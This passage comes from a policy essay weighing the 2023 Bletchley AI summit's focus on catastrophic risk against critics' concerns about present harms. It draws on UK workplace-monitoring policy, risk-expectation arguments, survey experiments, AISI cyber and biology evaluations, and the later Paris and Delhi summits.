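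The bill had no government backing, according to Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like*, and it has not become law. Labour, which won the 2024 election, had made a narrower promise to subject workplace surveillance technology to consultation and negotiation with unions or elected staff representatives. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 September, asked for views on how to do this. It covers tools that collect or analyse information about workers, whether or not they use AI. It cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, though other estimates of workplace monitoring range from 20% to 85%.

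Margolis and Drury (2026), in *UK Government Consults on Workplace Monitoring Technologies*, list three options: a statutory code of practice, a legal duty to consult and negotiate before introducing the technology, or guidance alone. The duty is closest to the TUC's bill, but it would leave out most of the bill's other measures, such as the audits and the reversed burden of proof. It would need a new Act of Parliament, and employment tribunals would enforce it, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consultation on new workplace monitoring technologies rules* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech* notes that the government named no preferred option.

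The TUC (2026) argued in July that AI had failed to deliver the promised productivity gains largely because employers routinely exclude workers from decisions about it. That is a strong causal claim, and British firms' long record of using digital tools badly would also explain some of the shortfall. In *Make Work Pay*, its September response to the consultation, the TUC pressed the government to keep its election promise. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who had spoken for the open letter in 2023 as a campaigner at Connected by Data, was one of the response's two authors. Hodge (2026) reported in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* that ministers were still considering the matter in early December.

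## The case for a narrow agenda, and the evidence since

The summit's organisers took unfair software seriously. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, told MPs the following week that biased AI was a safety risk, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said one roundtable had opened with a demonstration of a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. But he and his colleagues had good reasons for giving most of the summit to catastrophic risks.

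### A very large loss at a low probability

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) placed loss of control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He said that some experts thought it would never happen, and that people did not need to lose sleep over it. He still thought leaders had to act, because the consequences would be so serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it.

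A week earlier, the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, had set out the general principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on risk taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. People who want to examine the risk therefore have a much lighter burden of proof than those who want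 to set it aside, who have to be extremely sure they are right.

Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that over the next decade there is a one-in-1,000 chance of an AI-aided attack that kills 10 million people, and that faulty medical software is certain to kill 5,000. The attack almost certainly won't happen, but its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 10,000 deaths, twice that of the software. However, nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the attack's expected loss falls to 1,000 deaths and the software is the bigger problem.

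A government also has to consider how much its spending would reduce each risk. If testing models reduced the one-in-1,000 chance by a fiftieth, it would save 200 lives on average. If better regulation prevented a tenth of the software deaths, it would save 500. Regulation could then be the better use of the money, even though it addresses the smaller problem.

The journal version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI disasters. Price replies that risk managers nearly always work with rough and contested estimates. The second is "Pascal's mugging", the worry that anyone could block any project by alleging a big enough disaster. Price accepts the general point but thinks it hardly applies here, since the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny.

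This argument strongly supports putting catastrophic risk on the agenda, which Neff accepted when she praised the summit's horizon scanning, but it is much weaker as a reason to leave other topics off. Price says that concentrating on either short-term or long-term risks alone would be like tying one hand behind our back. Neff did not discuss expected losses in her remarks from the time, so any further reply is a reconstruction. She could say that many present harms are certain and need no discount for probability. She could also say that a lost job or an unfair refusal can't be converted into a number of deaths, so a calculation like the one above leaves out most of what she was talking about.

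### Regulators at home, agreement abroad

Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technologies, made the case to MPs for dividing the work. Existing regulators had expertise and legal powers in their own fields. The Information Commissioner had taken at least a couple of significant enforcement actions over AI and data protection, and the competition authority had published an initial report on foundation models. Mian said "the gap has been on the safety side", where the state was only beginning to build the ability to test frontier models before release.

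The companies could not fill this gap on their own. Clifford said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant chatbot rival, and that commercial pressure to release the next model early would be very strong. Companies also lacked the security services' knowledge of weapons and cyber threats. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, was part of a team that checked the six biggest AI companies against the government's list of good safety practices. None met all the standards, he wrote in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. Britain can pass a law to protect its own jobseekers, but a dangerous model released in California may reach Britain whatever Parliament decides.

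Neff wanted stronger regulators and new legislation, and dividing the work between the summit and domestic policy succeeds only if somebody does the domestic work. MPs pressed Mian on the same point. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, observed that the standard for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in more than a year. Tracey Crouch asked why the King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, did not contain the narrow AI Bill that the committee had recommended. Mian answered that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, Gill credited the summit with achieving its aims, "albeit narrow ones", but thought there was much to do at home on privacy, bias and misinformation.

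Britain had no law on frontier AI either. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note that the Labour government had promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not done so by July 2025.

The division is also less clear than Mian made it sound. AI-generated abuse imagery crosses borders as easily as a dangerous model does. The infrastructure monopolies Neff warned about would probably belong to American companies, and a British regulator acting alone would have limited power over them.

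### The United States and China at one table

In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank reports that British officials justified the summit's scope by pointing to other international forums already discussing AI. Those forums mostly dealt with other aspects of AI or consisted of richer countries. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia and Nigeria, belonged to none of the three forums Frank lists. Clifford called the Declaration the first shared statement on frontier AI and its risks, and both the United States and China signed it.

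The choice of subject probably helped. Frank points out that every country at the summit was party to the treaty banning biological weapons, so agreement on keeping such weapons out of reach should have been fairly easy. The discussion of cyberattacks seems to have covered only criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, although US policymakers worry a great deal about the Chinese state. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. He argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that no set of rules could properly be called global unless China signed it.

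But although the narrow agenda got China's signature on a general statement, China had no part in the most practical agreement. On the second day, the Chinese minister joined the session on the scientific report while Sunak met "like-minded" governments and nine companies to agree on a testing plan. Clifford said this had always been the plan, because the tests involved security cooperation and because Chinese and Western companies served separate markets.

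Neff agreed that Britain had to engage all the leading AI powers. She might have added, though this too is a reconstruction, that Britain can train its workers without China's agreement. A session on jobs also seems unlikely to have kept the Americans away. On the summit's first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London about an older person who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" But a wider agenda would have taken longer to negotiate, and the organisers had about ten weeks.

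### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics believed talk of extinction would make people care less about the harms AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

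As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they even raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

One result points the other way. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may have been chance. But only the second experiment had British participants, so it would be useful to repeat it in Britain.

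The experiments also provide some of the evidence that was missing when Neff spoke of the concerns "most people care about". In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their most pressing worries. The participants came from an online research panel and answered in 2024, and nobody asked them about digital skills. Still, Neff was probably right about the general question of what worries people.

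A reader can worry about two things at once, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions and a department has a fixed budget. A study that used five headlines and an immediate questionnaire cannot show how a government divides either. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Emma Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

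The evidence about institutions is thinner and less reassuring. Martin, who defended the summit, recalled that governments spent years warning of a "Cyber 9/11". He thinks they diverted effort to a threat that turned out to barely exist and paid too little attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. This is one experienced official's judgement about another technology. On AI, Mian told MPs that the Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. The government evidently found the Institute's work more urgent or more expensive, but regulators might not have received any more money if the Institute had never existed.

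### Cyberattacks and biology

The open letter to Sunak had called the existential risks remote, and Clifford himself thought in 2023 that the models then available posed relatively little danger. The organisers were making a prediction about later models, which has largely come true for cyberattacks.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the renamed Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. As recently as April, the notable result was a model completing an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The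 Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no defenders were trying to stop them, so an attacker using the public versions against a well-staffed company would have a harder time.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

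But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of the pooled results by Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. The models tested are also well over a year old, and the cyber results show how much can change in eight months. The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests did not make novices competent in a laboratory in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

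Neither study tests loss of control, the most disputed of the summit's subjects, but together they make it hard to describe the frontier agenda as a baseless distraction. The Institute that ran the cyber test is also one of the summit's main legacies. Neff had not called these risks imaginary, so the results weaken her position less than that of critics who had. They may even support it a little. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Resilience depends heavily on trained staff and well-run workplaces. Neff does not draw that connection in the comments discussed here, but it fits her view that safety is not only a technical problem.

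### What happened when the agenda widened

France and India chaired the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and France chose a much broader programme that included the future of work, AI in the public interest, and trust. About 90 government representatives came, according to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*. The broader agenda did not keep the United States or China away. Knott's *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* lists the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, and a Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, among the political leaders who attended.

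China supported the final statement of the February 2025 Paris summit, which had a broader agenda than Bletchley, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The refusals give the Bletchley organisers only some support, because the United States had changed governments the month before and the new administration might have refused a narrow safety declaration too. Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit to warn against heavy regulation.

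People who wanted more attention to catastrophic risk were unhappy with the Paris summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a turn to "boosterism" that abandoned the caution of the earlier summits. People who shared many of Neff's concerns were unhappy too. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute and attended as delegates, warned that talk of an AI arms race was about to push the public interest aside in favour of narrow industry interests. They thought companies and governments were setting the terms of that race in closed conversations elsewhere. Neff had made a similar complaint about Britain's growth plan a few weeks earlier.

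The 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris did discuss the subjects Neff had raised. According to Digital Journal's *How to build AI as a force for social good?* (2025), the debate covered the concentration of power in the biggest technology companies, but the summit generally avoided the disruption of labour. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, thought that AI's environmental impact had become a permanent issue in international politics. The summit's final statement proposed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on workplaces and training, which is more than Bletchley offered workers but gives them no new rights.

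A few days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had promised that the Institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Its new remit was to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team, shared with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI, including the production of child sexual abuse imagery. The Institute therefore took up one of the present harms Neff had raised, because it was a crime, while discrimination fell more clearly to other regulators. Neff had worried about the strength of those regulators from the start, and it matters more now than it did in 2023.

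India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 kept the agenda broad, with working groups on human capital and social inclusion as well as on safe and trusted AI. In June 2026 Britain held a summit on AI adoption, skills and workers, very close to the meeting Neff seemed to want in 2023. A summit on the right subject may still produce no policy, and it is too early to judge this one by its effects on workers. The government opened a consultation on workplace monitoring the following month, but Labour had promised it before coming to power, so the summit probably did little to bring it about.

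The ban on adapting AI models to make abuse imagery also came through ordinary British legislation. On this evidence, the organisers were right that national governments were better placed to deal with most of Neff's list, but too confident that those governments would act promptly.
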